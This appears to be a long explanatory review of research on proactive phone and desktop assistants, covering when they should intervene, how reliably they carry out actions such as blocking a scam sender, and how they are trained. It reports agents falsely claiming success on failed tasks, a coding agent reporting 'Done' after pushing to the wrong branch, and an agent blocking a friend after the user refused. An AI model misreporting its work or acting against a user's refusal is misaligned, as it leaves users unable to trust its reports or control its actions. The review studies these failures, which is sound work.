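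*HALO* divides needs into four kinds. A scam text would fall under risk, meaning a possible bad outcome that hasn't happened yet. Models did no better or worse on risks than on the other kinds. Annotators accepted 56% of the responses to risks and judged 22% premature but only 3% wrongly silent.

Many of the errors that make the agents look over-eager were probably premature warnings, not unwanted actions. Every scenario in the test contains a real need at some point, so an agent that stepped in "too early" was often right about the problem but spoke before it had enough evidence. Also, 69% of all responses only drew the user's attention to something, while 16% carried out an action.

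### Too much action or too little?

The same model can intervene too often in one test and too rarely in another. GPT-5.6 Luna almost never stayed silent in *HALO*, but it said nothing in more than a third of the accident windows. Qwen3.5-9B missed most of those windows and did well on KnowU-Bench, probably because it held back. But in *HALO*, it stepped in too early more than twice as often as it wrongly stayed silent.

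Benchmark results are hard to compare partly because the tests count different things. A single decision may cover one second of video, a moment in an afternoon's work or a whole task on a phone. A model that decides once a second has many more chances to interrupt than one that decides once per task, and Tang and colleagues' survey of the field converts such units to a common form before comparing benchmarks. The tests also define a good moment to step in differently, using anything from a habit in a hidden profile to an annotator's opinion.

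Even so, general models without special training err more often by stepping in unnecessarily or too soon. *Proactive Agent* reported the same tendency in GPT-4o in 2024. The opposite error is common in live video and among agents that only suggest an action when they have permission to take it. An assistant built on one of these models might therefore pester its user about texts like Bob's, yet hesitate to block an obvious scam even when the user has told it to.

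On a real phone, false alarms would make up a larger share of the errors because fewer messages call for intervention. In most of these tests, a third or more of the cases do, whereas the earlier example assumed that one message in 200 is a scam. In ProVoice-Bench, Qwen3-Omni with reasoning leaned towards silence, missing 25.8% of the cases that called for intervention and wrongly triggering on 16.9% of the rest. At the same error rates, on 10,000 text messages including 50 scams, it would miss about 13 scams and raise nearly 1,700 false alarms.

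## What happens when the decision is right but the action fails?

An assistant can correctly decide to step in and still fail to carry out the action. Chen and colleagues describe a KnowU-Bench run in which the agent worked out that on Tuesday afternoons its user deletes screenshots more than 30 days old. It opened the Gallery app at the right time and reached the screenshots, but previews and pop-ups diverted it and it never deleted the old ones. A few leftover screenshots do no harm, but if an assistant tried and failed to block the scammer posing as the user's bank, the scammer could keep writing to the user.

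### How a block can fail

To block a sender, a GUI agent might have to open the messaging app, select the thread, open its menu, tap "block" and confirm. It can fail in several ways:

- It blocks the wrong thread. Something similar happened in a KnowU-Bench shopping task, where the agent removed expensive clothes from the cart in one app although the user preferred to shop in another.
- It leaves a step unfinished. An agent in *JarvisGUI* (2026), a test of agents that work across several devices, had to turn every line of a document into a bulleted list. It formatted only some of the lines, then judged the task complete.
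- A pop-up gets in the way, as in the gallery run.
- It reports a block that never happened.

False reports of success can be very common. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sequential Interaction*, tested a system that splits desktop tasks among several GUI agents. It failed 125 of 233 tasks and reported success on 111 of those failures. According to *GUI vs. CLI* (2026), agents often click through a plausible series of steps and stop without checking that the program saved the change. Programming agents have the same problem. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), overstated success made up 69% of the unfaithful claims. One agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch, a mistake similar to blocking the wrong message thread.

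A failed action that the user doesn't know about can be worse than silence. If the assistant stays silent, the user is as wary as before and may still recognise the scam. If it reports that it has blocked the fake bank when the block has failed, the user may trust the scammer's next text because it got through. The user also no longer sees a reason to block the sender by hand.

### How reliable does a block have to be?

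Execution reliability, q, is the probability that the assistant completes its chosen action correctly, on the right target. If a block takes five steps and each independently succeeds 97% of the time, q is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so roughly one block in seven fails.

The earlier loss table assumed that every block works. To drop that assumption, suppose that a failed block costs the same as silence, which is 100 if the text is a scam and nothing if it is harmless. At a 90% chance of a scam, a successful block then has an expected loss of 6.5, a failed one 90, and asking 13.8. Blocking is better than asking when

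6.5q + 90(1 − q) < 13.8
q > 76.2 / 83.5 ≈ 0.91.

If blocking takes five steps, each step must succeed at least about 98.2% of the time for blocking to be a better choice than asking. At 97% per step, trying to block has an expected loss of 18.3, so the assistant should ask, even though blocking would be better if it were certain to work.

The less reliable the assistant is, the more certain it has to be about the scam before it blocks.

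| Execution reliability | Reliability of each of five steps | Blocking beats asking when the chance of a scam is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 63% |
| 98% | 99.6% | 67% |
| 95% | 99.0% | 75% |
| 91% | 98.2% | about 90% |
| 86% | 97% | never |

Below a reliability of about 89.5%, asking is better even if the text is certainly a scam.

This calculation assumes that a user who is asked can block the sender reliably, most likely by doing it themselves. If the agent performs the block after the user agrees, the block can fail in the same way, and asking doesn't prevent that. The calculation also understates the harm of some failures. Blocking the wrong thread leaves the scammer unblocked and cuts off an innocent person. If a false report of success raised the loss for an unblocked scam from 100 to 150, the required reliability at a 90% chance of a scam would rise from 91% to 94%.

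### After the user agrees

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that ask first and then do the work themselves. Its benchmark, PARE-Bench, has 143 scenarios set in simulated email, messaging, calendar, shopping and other apps. In the observing stage, the assistant can read information in the apps but can't change anything, and it either waits or proposes a task. If the user accepts, the assistant enters the executing stage, where it has full access to the apps' functions and works alone until it finishes or finds the task impossible.

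GPT-5-mini simulates the user. It moves through the apps one screen at a time, as a person would, and is instructed to reject vague or mistaken proposals. Nathani and colleagues ran each scenario four times with each of seven models, using the same model to observe and execute.

| Model | Proposals accepted | Success rate | Succeeded at least once in four runs | Succeeded in all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
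| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 42.0% | 60.8% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 42.1% | 64.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 37.4% | 57.3% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.2% | 35.1% | 59.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 63.7% | 18.5% | 35.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4% | 10.0% | 23.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17.6% | 3.0% | 7.7% | 0.7% |

The gap between acceptance and success reflects more than failed execution. Acceptance is a share of proposals and success is a share of scenario runs, so a run in which the assistant never proposed the right thing lowers only the success rate. Still, the user accepted Qwen's proposals nearly as often as Gemini 3 Flash's, but Qwen succeeded less than half as often. Nathani and colleagues conclude that small models fail mainly at carrying out tasks, and less at working out what the user wants.

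The results from repeated runs matter more for a developer considering whether to let an assistant block people. If Claude had an independent 42% chance of success on each run of every scenario, it would succeed at least once in four runs in 89% of scenarios and all four times in only 3%. The actual figures are 60.8% and 18.2%, so it must do some tasks fairly reliably and others almost never. An overall success rate is therefore a poor guide to q for a particular action, and the developer has to test the block itself many times.

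Agents that operate desktop computers are inconsistent too. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5 completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats "outcome consistency" as a separate part of reliability, because users can't tell whether running a task again will give the same result.

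Nathani and colleagues also made the apps' functions fail at random. Even when 40% of calls failed, Claude's success rate stayed between 40% and 45%, while Llama's fell from 20% to 8%. Claude presumably coped because a failed call returns an error the model can respond to. A tap that misses its button may leave the screen unchanged and return no error.

Another test added two to six irrelevant notifications a minute. Success rates held steady for Claude and Qwen but fell for Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama. The share of proposals the user accepted barely changed in either test, so a developer who tracked only acceptance would have missed the drop in success.

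Sometimes the simulated user read more before deciding on a proposal, which Nathani and colleagues interpret as a sign that the proposal came too early. This happened with 18% of Claude's proposals, 23% of GPT-5's and 75% of Gemma's. It can happen when the assistant has read a whole email and the user has seen only the preview. For most of these proposals, the run reached its ten-turn limit before the user decided. An assistant that proposes blocking a sender before the user has opened the message would probably do better to quote the part that revealed the scam.

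The choice of simulated user affects all these figures. On a subset of 50 scenarios, replacing GPT-5-mini with Claude as the user cut the Claude assistant's acceptance rate from 80% to 50% and its success rate from 46% to 26%. With Qwen as the user, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded more often than Claude (44.5% to 36.5%), so Nathani and colleagues' statement that the assistants kept the same order whichever model played the user isn't quite right for success rates. None of the simulated users could see what the assistant was doing in the apps, so they had little chance of catching a false report.

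### When the screen does something unexpected

The assistants in PARE-Bench call the apps' functions directly, so they never have to close a pop-up. *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that work through the screen. Its benchmark, AnTrap, contains 236 Android tasks and adds one mishap to each run while keeping the task possible. The ten kinds of mishap are based on problems the researchers saw when they ran agents on real phones.

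Some mishaps, such as a permission request, an advertisement or an unresponsive screen, come from the phone. Others imitate the agent's own mistakes. For instance, the software might shift a tap by 20 to 50 pixels or redirect it from "Confirm" to "Cancel". The table shows six of the ten.

| Mishap | People | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GUI-Owl-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 74.2% | 72.9% | 63.1% |
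| Pop-up or other interruption | 94.1% | 64.8% | 61.9% | 43.2% |
| Tap lands off target | 94.1% | 69.9% | 68.6% | 59.3% |
| Tap does something other than intended | – | 69.5% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| Phone stops responding for a while | 93.2% | 63.1% | 63.6% | 42.4% |
| Phone jumps to another screen | 92.8% | 63.1% | 61.4% | 26.3% |
| Phone keeps going back a screen | – | 61.9% | 62.3% | 35.6% |

These scores count a task as solved if the agent succeeds in any of three attempts, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower. Pop-ups didn't lower people's scores, but they lowered Claude's by about nine points and GUI-Owl-7B's by 20. If a pop-up reduced the reliability of a block in the same proportion as it reduced Claude's score, a 95% reliable block would become 83% reliable, which is too low for blocking ever to be better than asking. Real pop-ups don't appear every time, but an assistant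 could reasonably treat one as a reason to stop and ask.

The agents generally recovered better from a single bad tap than from problems that lasted several steps. Models that reason before acting scored higher overall, but these problems lowered their scores about as much as those of models that don't. Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, dropped by 6.1 points with reasoning and 5.8 without.

Gan and colleagues then tested whether practice would help, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Training on ordinary tasks raised GUI-Owl-7B's score with pop-ups from 43.2% to 45.3%, while training on tasks with pop-ups raised it to 54.2%. When the phone kept going back a screen, practice raised the score by less than one point. A model trained on all ten mishaps together reached only 46.2% with pop-ups, so the larger gain came from specialising in one problem.

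### When a correction makes things worse

A developer might add a second model that monitors the agent and corrects it when a failure looks likely. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) found that this can backfire even when the predictions are good. Its monitoring model had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success 94% of the time. When the model predicted a failure, it either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning to the agent's instructions.

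On questions that require facts from several documents, undoing actions cut the success rate of an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. An agent running on GLM-4.7 was no better off in any version of the test and slightly worse off in most. The reason is that a correction can rescue a run that would have failed, but it can also ruin one that would have succeeded. Let F be the share of tasks that the agent fails without help, R the share of those failures that corrections rescue, and D the share of successes that they ruin. Corrections help when F × R is greater than (1 − F) × D, or

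F > D / (R + D).

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, corrections turned about 12% of failures into successes and about 56% of successes into failures. At those rates, they should help overall only if the agent fails more than 82% of the time. This agent failed about 89% of the time, and corrections did help. In the full test, warnings raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

Blocking a sender is a much easier task, which makes corrections harder to justify. If an agent succeeded 86% of the time and a watcher fixed half of the 14% that failed, the watcher would have to spoil fewer than about 8% of the blocks that would have worked to raise the overall success rate. These figures apply the formula to phone agents, which Vasudev and colleagues didn't test.

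Nearly all the damage came from corrections in the first two steps, when the agent was often about to succeed. One early undo could make it abandon a correct answer and search unnecessarily. Even perfect predictions would have raised success on the document questions by only four to eight points. Choosing the better of two finished attempts could have helped more, but an assistant can't do that with an action such as blocking a sender. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) similarly concludes that developers of programming agents should judge an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure.

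### Using direct functions instead of taps

An assistant that performs fewer steps has fewer chances to fail. When blocking a number takes five taps that are each 97% reliable, blocking never beats asking. If a single "block this number" function with 97% reliability replaced those taps, blocking would beat asking whenever the chance of a scam was above about 70%.

*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared screen agents with programming agents that control Android through typed commands. In one example, the screen agent needed seven steps to delete a video. The programming agent needed three: list the files, delete the right one and list them again to check. On 45 tasks chosen to suit typed commands, the programming agents succeeded 61–69% of the time and the screen agents 22–33%.

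On AndroidWorld, a standard set of phone tasks, the best command-line agent led the screen agents by only 71.8% to 69.3% and took almost as many steps. It also ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model than the screen agents used, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the commands. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (2026) used the same model for both methods, though not on phone tasks, and found differences of four points or less, with the screen version ahead in two of the four comparisons. Assistants also often fail on PARE-Bench, where they use direct functions, so such functions can't be expected to solve the problem alone.

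Access is another obstacle. *AppCopilot* (2025) explains that assistants from outside companies usually can't reach an app's internal functions, which is why so many of them tap the screen. Deeplinks, which are addresses that open a particular screen inside an app, partly solve this. In *From Tapping to Hopping* (2026), agents trained to use deeplinks took 15–21% fewer steps and succeeded more often than agents that only tapped. A deeplink to the scammer's thread would also give the assistant one less chance to open the wrong thread.

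### Checking the result

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Act Blindly*, trained an agent called VeriGUI to predict what each tap should change and compare the next screen with its prediction. Training penalized wrongly claiming that a tap had worked four times as heavily as wrongly reporting a failure. The researchers then tested agents on cases where the history listed an action as done but the screen hadn't changed. The larger VeriGUI model chose a correct next action 52.5% of the time, compared with 37.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 21.9% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 seldom repeated the failed action, so it usually chose a different wrong one.

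VeriGUI is trained on the assumption that a failed tap leaves the screen unchanged. But opening the wrong thread changes the screen, and blocking the wrong person may look exactly like success. A better way to check a block is to open the phone's list of blocked numbers afterwards and compare it with the number that sent the text. This would reveal if the assistant had used the wrong thread, left a step unfinished or only imagined the block, and it can't interrupt the block because it comes after the attempt.

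The check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the assistant's attempts to block a sender work 86% of the time, the message has a 90% chance of being a scam, and the assistant asks the user to block the sender whenever it notices that it has failed. Trying to block first is then better than asking first as long as the assistant notices at least 42% of its failures. The desktop system that Yu and colleagues tested fell far short of that, reporting success in 89% of its failures. Trying again also carries a risk. If the assistant wrongly concludes that the block failed, repeating the taps could let the scammer back in, because in many apps the "block" button turns into "unblock".

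### Undoing the action and telling the user

Instead of blocking the sender, the assistant could quarantine the thread in a separate folder that sends no notifications but that the user can open at any time. This would reduce the harm from making a wrong decision or hiding the wrong thread, because the user could still read Bob's messages. It would help much less when the action fails, because nearly all of the expected loss from a failed attempt comes from the scam that is still in the inbox. If quarantine lowered the loss for wrongly hiding a harmless message from 20 to 8, the reliability required at a 90% chance of a scam would fall only from 91% to 90%.

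There is little direct evidence on reversible actions, and the undo test by Vasudev and colleagues gives reason not to expect too much from them. Their software restored the agents' surroundings exactly, yet the agents often did worse afterwards. Restoring a thread for a person is simpler, but it works only if the person finds out that the thread is missing. Some actions are also harder to undo. The KnowU-Bench agent that blocked the suspicious sender also reported the thread as spam, and the user may have no way to withdraw that report.

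The assistant therefore needs to tell the user what it did, and it should base that message on the check because its memory of its own taps is unreliable. If it writes "I blocked the number ending 4417, and it is now on your blocked list", the user can verify the block and knows where to reverse it. If the check shows that the block failed, "I tried to block this number, but it can still text you" warns the user of a failure they might not otherwise notice. Because these messages interrupt people, the assistant could leave successful blocks for a daily summary, but it should report a failed one before the scammer texts again.

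## How can models be taught to step in at the right moments?

General-purpose models often step in when they shouldn't, and a small change to the prompt can make them almost never step in. Several research groups have therefore tried to train models to judge better when to act. The main obstacle is that nobody has a large record of moments when an assistant should or shouldn't have spoken up, so these groups have mostly had other models invent the situations and judge the responses.

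### Learning from simulated users

*Proactive Agent*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, built its ProactiveBench dataset with a method that later work followed. Its team recorded what people did on their computers while coding, writing and going about daily life. GPT-4o then invented scenarios, users and streams of events based on these recordings. An agent proposed tasks as the events came in, and a simulated user accepted or rejected them. This produced 6,790 training events, while the 233 test events came from real users.

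The aim was to maximise acceptance, which meant making proposals the user took up and staying silent when the user needed nothing. To score this automatically, the team collected human judgements on 1,760 cases and trained a small Llama model to imitate them. Models without this training were poor judges. In a test with 30 offers that people considered unnecessary, GPT-4o accepted every one, while the trained judge rejected them all. The trained judge was less reliable about silence, approving 6 of 30 silences in which the user had needed help.

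Training on the simulated events helped only modestly. Qwen2-7B's precision rose from 44.00% to 49.78%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 38.16% to 49.76%. About half of the trained models' interventions were still unwarranted, as were about half of GPT-4o's. The trained Qwen model's scores imply that it stayed silent in only about 2% of the test events.

### PRISM separates need from acceptance

*PRISM*, published in February 2026, adapts the expected-loss rule to two estimates. A quick pass of the model gives p_need, the probability that the user needs help, and p_accept, the probability that the user would accept an offer of it. The assistant steps in when

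p_accept ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN),

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN is the cost of failing to give needed help. When help is certainly needed, this is the ordinary cost-based threshold. The threshold rises as need becomes less likely. If p_accept is within a set margin of the threshold (0.1 in the main setting), the model reasons at greater length and estimates again. Otherwise the quick answer stands.

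Suppose a missed scam does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. For the text from the supposed bank, the quick pass gives a 40% chance that the user needs help (p_need) and a 30% chance that they would accept a warning. The threshold for warning is 1 / (1 + 0.4 × 9), or about 22%. Since 30% is above the threshold, the assistant would warn the user, but the two figures are close enough to trigger the slower pass. If that pass raises p_need to 75% because the bank has never used this number, the threshold falls to 13% and the assistant warns the user. If it lowers p_need to 8% because the text came from the bank's usual number, the threshold rises to 58% and the assistant stays silent.

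To train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to make these estimates, the team first had a larger one, DeepSeek-R1, run the procedure on ProactiveBench's training events. They gave each of the larger model's decisions one point if the user accepted the offer, then subtracted the squared error in p_need. If the larger model had predicted a need, they also subtracted the squared error in p_accept. With estimates of 90% for need and 80% for acceptance, a needed and accepted offer scores 1 − 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.95. If the user neither needed nor accepted the help, the same estimates score 0 − 0.81 − 0.64 = −1.45. The team kept the 1,800 highest-scoring examples, less than a third of the original data, and trained Qwen3-8B to imitate them.

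PRISM had a precision of 77.05% at 98.88% recall, compared with 49.78% at 100% for the Qwen model from *Proactive Agent*. This comparison probably overstates PRISM's advantage, because the scores came from different judges. The earlier models' figures are copied from *Proactive Agent*, which used its own trained judge, while PRISM's came from a vote of three general models, including GPT-4o. The vote agreed with human volunteers on 89.1% of 229 events, and human experts put PRISM's precision at 74.01%, so the vote didn't greatly inflate PRISM's score. But the change of judge may still account for some of the 27-point gap.

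PRISM may also have learned little about staying silent. Its precision, recall and accuracy (76.39%) together imply that it offered help in about 99% of the test events. Without the training, Qwen3-8B offered help in about 61% of them, with a precision of 73.33% and a recall of 73.79%. PRISM seems to have gained mainly by making more offers that the judges liked. The team's filtering of the examples may have contributed to this. If only an accepted offer earns the point, a correct silence can score at most zero, so keeping the highest-scoring examples favours those in which the model spoke.

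Using slow reasoning selectively looks more promising. In a separate test, the quick pass alone had a precision of 71.08%. Sending about 11% of cases to the slower pass raised this to 78.81%, and 95% of responses still arrived within about 0.2 seconds. Sending every case to the slower pass took longer and gave a precision of only 75.17%, although with 233 events that difference could easily be chance.

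### When a fixed threshold beats the formula

A fixed threshold beat a cost-based one in the PRISM test described earlier, which used Qwen3-8B without this training. The test also included the need-based threshold. F1 combines precision and recall in one score.

| Threshold for stepping in | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50% | 92.42% | 71.96% | 80.74% |
| Based on need and costs | 72.41% | 68.29% | 70.29% |
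| Based on costs alone | 38.54% | 59.67% | 46.83% |

The PRISM team blames poorly calibrated probabilities, which is plausible because the formula turns an error in p_need into an error in the threshold. With the nine-to-one costs above, a true p_need of 60% gives a threshold of about 16%. A model that underestimates p_need at 10% would set the threshold at 53% and ignore many users who wanted help. A fixed threshold avoids this error but doesn't adapt to the stakes.

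The figures don't fit the published formula. Since p_need can't exceed 1, the need-based threshold can never be lower than the one based on costs alone. With the same costs and estimates, it should therefore never lead to more interventions, but in the test it led to about twice as many. According to an appendix, all reported results use a different formula, C_FN × p_need / (C_FA + C_FN × p_need). This formula raises the threshold for intervening as need increases, which is backwards. In the bank example, it would set the threshold at 78% instead of 22%. The appendix introduces it while describing a summary score, so it may not apply to every table, but it would explain the higher number of interventions in this one. The test is therefore weak evidence against the published formula, even if the warning about calibration is sound.

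### Deciding whether to help before working out how

On a phone, a model also has to choose the right action once it decides to step in. *ProactiveMobile* (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference, tests this on 3,660 cases. Each case describes the user, the state of the phone, outside conditions such as the weather, and the user's recent activity, as either text or screenshots. The model must either do nothing or choose the right sequence of functions from a set of 63.

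Kong and colleagues fine-tuned a model with about seven billion parameters on 8,876 further examples. Its success rate rose from 1.61% to 20.82%, compared with 11.37% for GPT-5. It also acted in 13.76% of the cases that called for no action, compared with 39.20% for GPT-5. The test did not measure whether the chosen functions would work. As Chen and colleagues point out, it only requires models to predict an action, not carry it out on a live phone.

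The training format can greatly affect how often a model acts when it shouldn't. When Kong and colleagues trained the model to output only function calls, it acted in 93% of the cases where no action was needed. When they trained it to write a suggestion in plain words as well, the rate fell to 14%. Perhaps a model learns to write "no recommendation" more easily than to output an empty list.

In *Perceive Before Reasoning*, Ding, Hong and colleagues (2026) go further by giving the two decisions to separate models. Their system, PRPF, starts with a gate of about 0.1 billion parameters that estimates the probability that the user needs help. One part of the gate uses the user's long-term habits, and another uses the last four screens. If the probability is below 78%, the system stops. Otherwise, the gate picks the five most likely of 14 kinds of task, which leaves about 20 functions to consider.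 A 9-billion-parameter model then reasons about what to do and can still decide to do nothing.

The researchers set the gate's threshold to miss at most 10% of the development cases that needed help while filtering out as many of the others as possible. On the test cases, the gate wrongly stopped 239 of the 2,410 that needed help and let through 169 of the 1,250 that didn't.

PRPF trains the larger model first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which scores several attempts at each case and favours the better ones. Correctly stepping in can earn points for choosing the right functions and filling in their details. Silence can't earn those points, so the rewards would favour acting without an adjustment. PRPF therefore gives correct silence a bonus of 6 points, compared with weights of 3 for the functions and 2.5 for their details. It also penalises a false intervention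 even when the output is perfectly formatted.

| Model on the ProactiveMobile test | Success rate | Acted when no help was needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33.69% | 23.84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.24% | 26.11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.56% | 13.49% |
| PRPF | 41.15% | 7.21% |
| PRPF without the gate model | 38.33% | 10.38% |
| PRPF without reinforcement learning | 39.67% | 15.56% |

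Reinforcement learning prevented more unwanted actions than the gate did. Ding, Hong and colleagues didn't test the silence bonus separately, so it is unclear how much of this effect came from the bonus. Together, the gate and the shorter list of functions let PRPF use 69.3% less computation than Kong and colleagues' model, which matters for an assistant that checks every notification.

The success rates reported for PRPF (41.15%) and for Kong and colleagues' model (20.82%) probably count different things. Kong and colleagues' model correctly did nothing in about 86% of the cases that needed no help. If those counted as successes, they alone would have given it a score of about 29%, which is higher than the one reported. PRPF's score must include such cases, because it scored 65.15% on the text cases and only about half of those called for help. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same 9B model is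 a fairer comparison, and PRPF beats it by about seven points.

When correct silence counts as success, an agent that never acted would score 34%, about the same as GPT-5.5. Correct silences would account for roughly 1,160 of PRPF's 1,506 successes. That would leave about 350 successes among the 2,410 cases that called for help, or one in seven, so PRPF is much better at staying silent when it should than at helping when help is needed.

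### Rewarding good timing

The right time to step in is often a window rather than a single moment. A warning about a slow romance scam, for example, could be useful at any point between the first real evidence and the first payment. In *ProActor*, Ding, He and colleagues (2026) train a model on such windows. Their agent follows conversations between professionals and customers and proposes software actions, such as looking up an order.

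Another model labels the windows by reading each whole conversation and marking the turns at which each action would have been useful. The agent sees only the conversation so far. During training it makes several attempts at each turn, and a judge model scores them against a written description of good proactive behaviour. One version of the reward uses only the judge's score. The other combines that score with a measure of how well the actions match the labels, and gradually increases the judge's share to 30%.

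The timing score below is the share of proposals, from 0 to 1, that came before their window closed. A false trigger is an action the agent marked as ready although the labels didn't support it.

| Model | Customer service: timing | Customer service: false triggers | Home loans: timing | Home loans: false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B with reasoning | 0.184 | 3.1% | 0.004 | 0.1% |
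| ProActor, judge reward | 0.235 | 7.1% | 0.085 | 3.6% |
| ProActor, mixed reward | 0.252 | 10.9% | 0.050 | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.178 | 2.5% | 0.076 | 0.01% |

ProActor's timing improved, but its false triggers increased. On customer service, the mixed reward produced the best timing of any model tested, but also more than three times as many false triggers as the untrained model with reasoning. On home loans, Gemini came close to ProActor's best timing with almost no false triggers, and it ranked first on the researchers' combined index. Training the model only to copy the labelled moments did worse on customer service than training it with either reward, with a timing score of 0.210 and 9.1% false triggers.

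The timing score may encourage models to act too early, because it gives full credit to any proposal made before the window closes, however early. An assistant trained this way on scams might warn about the photo of the dog as soon as it arrived. A reward for fraud warnings would also need to penalise warnings made before the window opens. But the labelling method would suit fraud well, since investigators often know how a conversation ended and could work backwards to the first message that should have prompted a warning.

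### Acceptance is a poor substitute for benefit

*Proactive Agent* and *PRISM* both treat a user's acceptance as a sign that an intervention was right. This is reasonable for code suggestions, but in fraud cases the people who most need a warning may reject it, which can train a model not to warn them.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that the user needs help, but the scammer has been so convincing that there is only a 10% chance the user would accept a warning. If a missed scam counts nine times as much as a false alarm, as before, PRISM requires about an 11% chance of acceptance, so the assistant stays silent. The rule counts a rejected warning as a false alarm even if the scam was real. If a missed scam counted 100 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold would fall to about 1% and the assistant would warn the user. A developer can therefore partly compensate by giving missed scams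 more weight, but the rule still doesn't count the benefit of a warning that the user rejects and then remembers when the scammer asks for money.

Acceptance data are also incomplete because, as Tang and colleagues note in their survey, an assistant sees how the user reacts to a suggestion but gets no reaction when it stays silent. A model trained on those reactions will favour moments when people readily accept suggestions, and may never learn about users it could have helped. *PRISM* reweights its acceptance data to reduce this bias, but reweighting can't show what would have happened in situations where the assistant never spoke.

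A better training target is whether the intervention improved the outcome. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) takes this approach with a monitor for programming agents. Before each action, the monitor either lets the agent continue or gives it feedback. The monitor's training uses hindsight, including how the recorded run ended. It should intervene only when there is good reason to expect feedback to make the agent more likely to finish the task, not just because an action looks slightly wrong.

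For a messaging assistant, the equivalent would be whether the user kept their money, which is much harder to observe. Tang and colleagues suggest trials that randomly vary whether the assistant steps in at real moments, where this is safe and ethical. Withholding a warning about a probable scam would be hard to defend. A trial could more reasonably cover doubtful messages, where nobody knows whether a warning does more good than harm. Of the 13 datasets and studies the survey compares, only two measured outcomes for people, and neither followed them long term.

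### How training can produce a silent model

A developer who penalises false alarms too heavily may get a model that rarely intervenes. When the *Proactive Agent* team let GPT-4o revise its proposals using feedback from the trained judge, its precision rose from 48% to 55%, but its recall fell from 98% to 57%. Kong and colleagues got a more extreme result when they trained their model to reason before making a suggestion. It acted in only 2.06% of the cases that needed no action, but its overall success rate fell from 20.82% to 8.02%. PRPF had good overall results but wrongly stayed silent in 34.8% of all the screenshot cases.

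Rare threats make this worse, and may have done so for the video models that missed car crashes. Suppose a developer trains a model on the inbox from the earlier example, with 50 scams in 10,000 messages, and penalises every mistake equally. The detector in that example makes about 102 mistakes, while a model that never warns anyone makes only 50, so training would favour the model that never warns. Training would favour the detector only if a missed scam were penalised more than about 2.1 times as heavily as a false alarm.

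Developers can also train the model on a more even mix of cases. PRPF does this for its gate by repeating the examples that call for no help. A scam detector would need extra examples of scams instead. The developer then has to correct the model's probabilities for the real base rate.

### Has anyone tested this on rare, costly threats?

None of these projects tested its training on threats that are both rare and serious. ProactiveBench covers coding, writing and daily life. About two-thirds of the ProactiveMobile test cases warrant help, mostly with everyday tasks such as office work and food. ProActor's conversations are about customer service and mortgages. *PRISM* varied the penalties for errors, but treated a missed need as at most four times as bad as a false alarm. In the earlier loss table, silently letting a scam through was 100 times as bad as a needless warning.

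PRPF would raise false alarms too often to be useful for scam warnings, even at the rate it achieved on text cases, where it did best. It acted in 1.75% of the text cases that required no action. At that rate, an assistant checking 10,000 messages, 50 of them scams, would raise about 174 false alarms. If it also caught 90% of the scams, only about one warning in five would be correct.

The *PRISM* paper warns that a gate based on costs and benefits could suppress critical security warnings, and calls for hard safety constraints to prevent this. One such constraint might require the model to warn the user whenever a scam is likely enough, no matter how unlikely the user is to welcome the warning. The developer would still have to test whether the model recognises scams.

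Measuring how often a model misses scams takes far more data than ProactiveBench offers. If 0.5% of messages are scams, a random sample of 233 would contain about one. To be 95% confident that a model misses fewer than 5% of scams, a developer would need to see it catch 59 out of 59. Finding that many would take nearly 12,000 ordinary messages, or about eight months of one person's texts. It would be quicker to collect confirmed scams separately to measure missed threats, then run the same model on several months of ordinary messages to count false alarms.

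## When should the assistant ask first, and what if the user says no?

In the KnowU-Bench run described earlier, the agent asked the user whether to act on an ordinary text from an unknown number, "Hi, this is Bob, my new number." The user clearly said no, but the agent then blocked Bob as a spammer. Chen and colleagues classify the run as a violation of a refusal, but the agent made three separate mistakes, and each needs its own fix.

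The agent misread the message. The sender doesn't ask the recipient to send money, share a code or click a link. Chen and colleagues attribute the error partly to the message's superficial resemblance to other texts from unknown numbers.

The agent also ignored the refusal. That would have been wrong even if Bob had been a scammer, because the agent had offered the user a choice and then taken it back. In KnowU-Bench, even the best-performing model on this measure stopped after only 83% of refusals. Developers can enforce a refusal in the surrounding software by withholding the blocking function for a sender once the user has said no. This is harder with an agent that taps the screen, because the software can't distinguish a tap on "block" from any other tap.

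Finally, the agent had probably never proposed the action it took. The task was about saving contacts, so it presumably asked whether to save Bob's number. The user said no, and the agent blocked Bob, who was a friend. Even a yes wouldn't have authorized the block. A vague question such as "Shall I deal with this?" makes this mistake more likely because a yes or no could apply to almost any action, whereas "Shall I save this number as Bob's?" covers only one.

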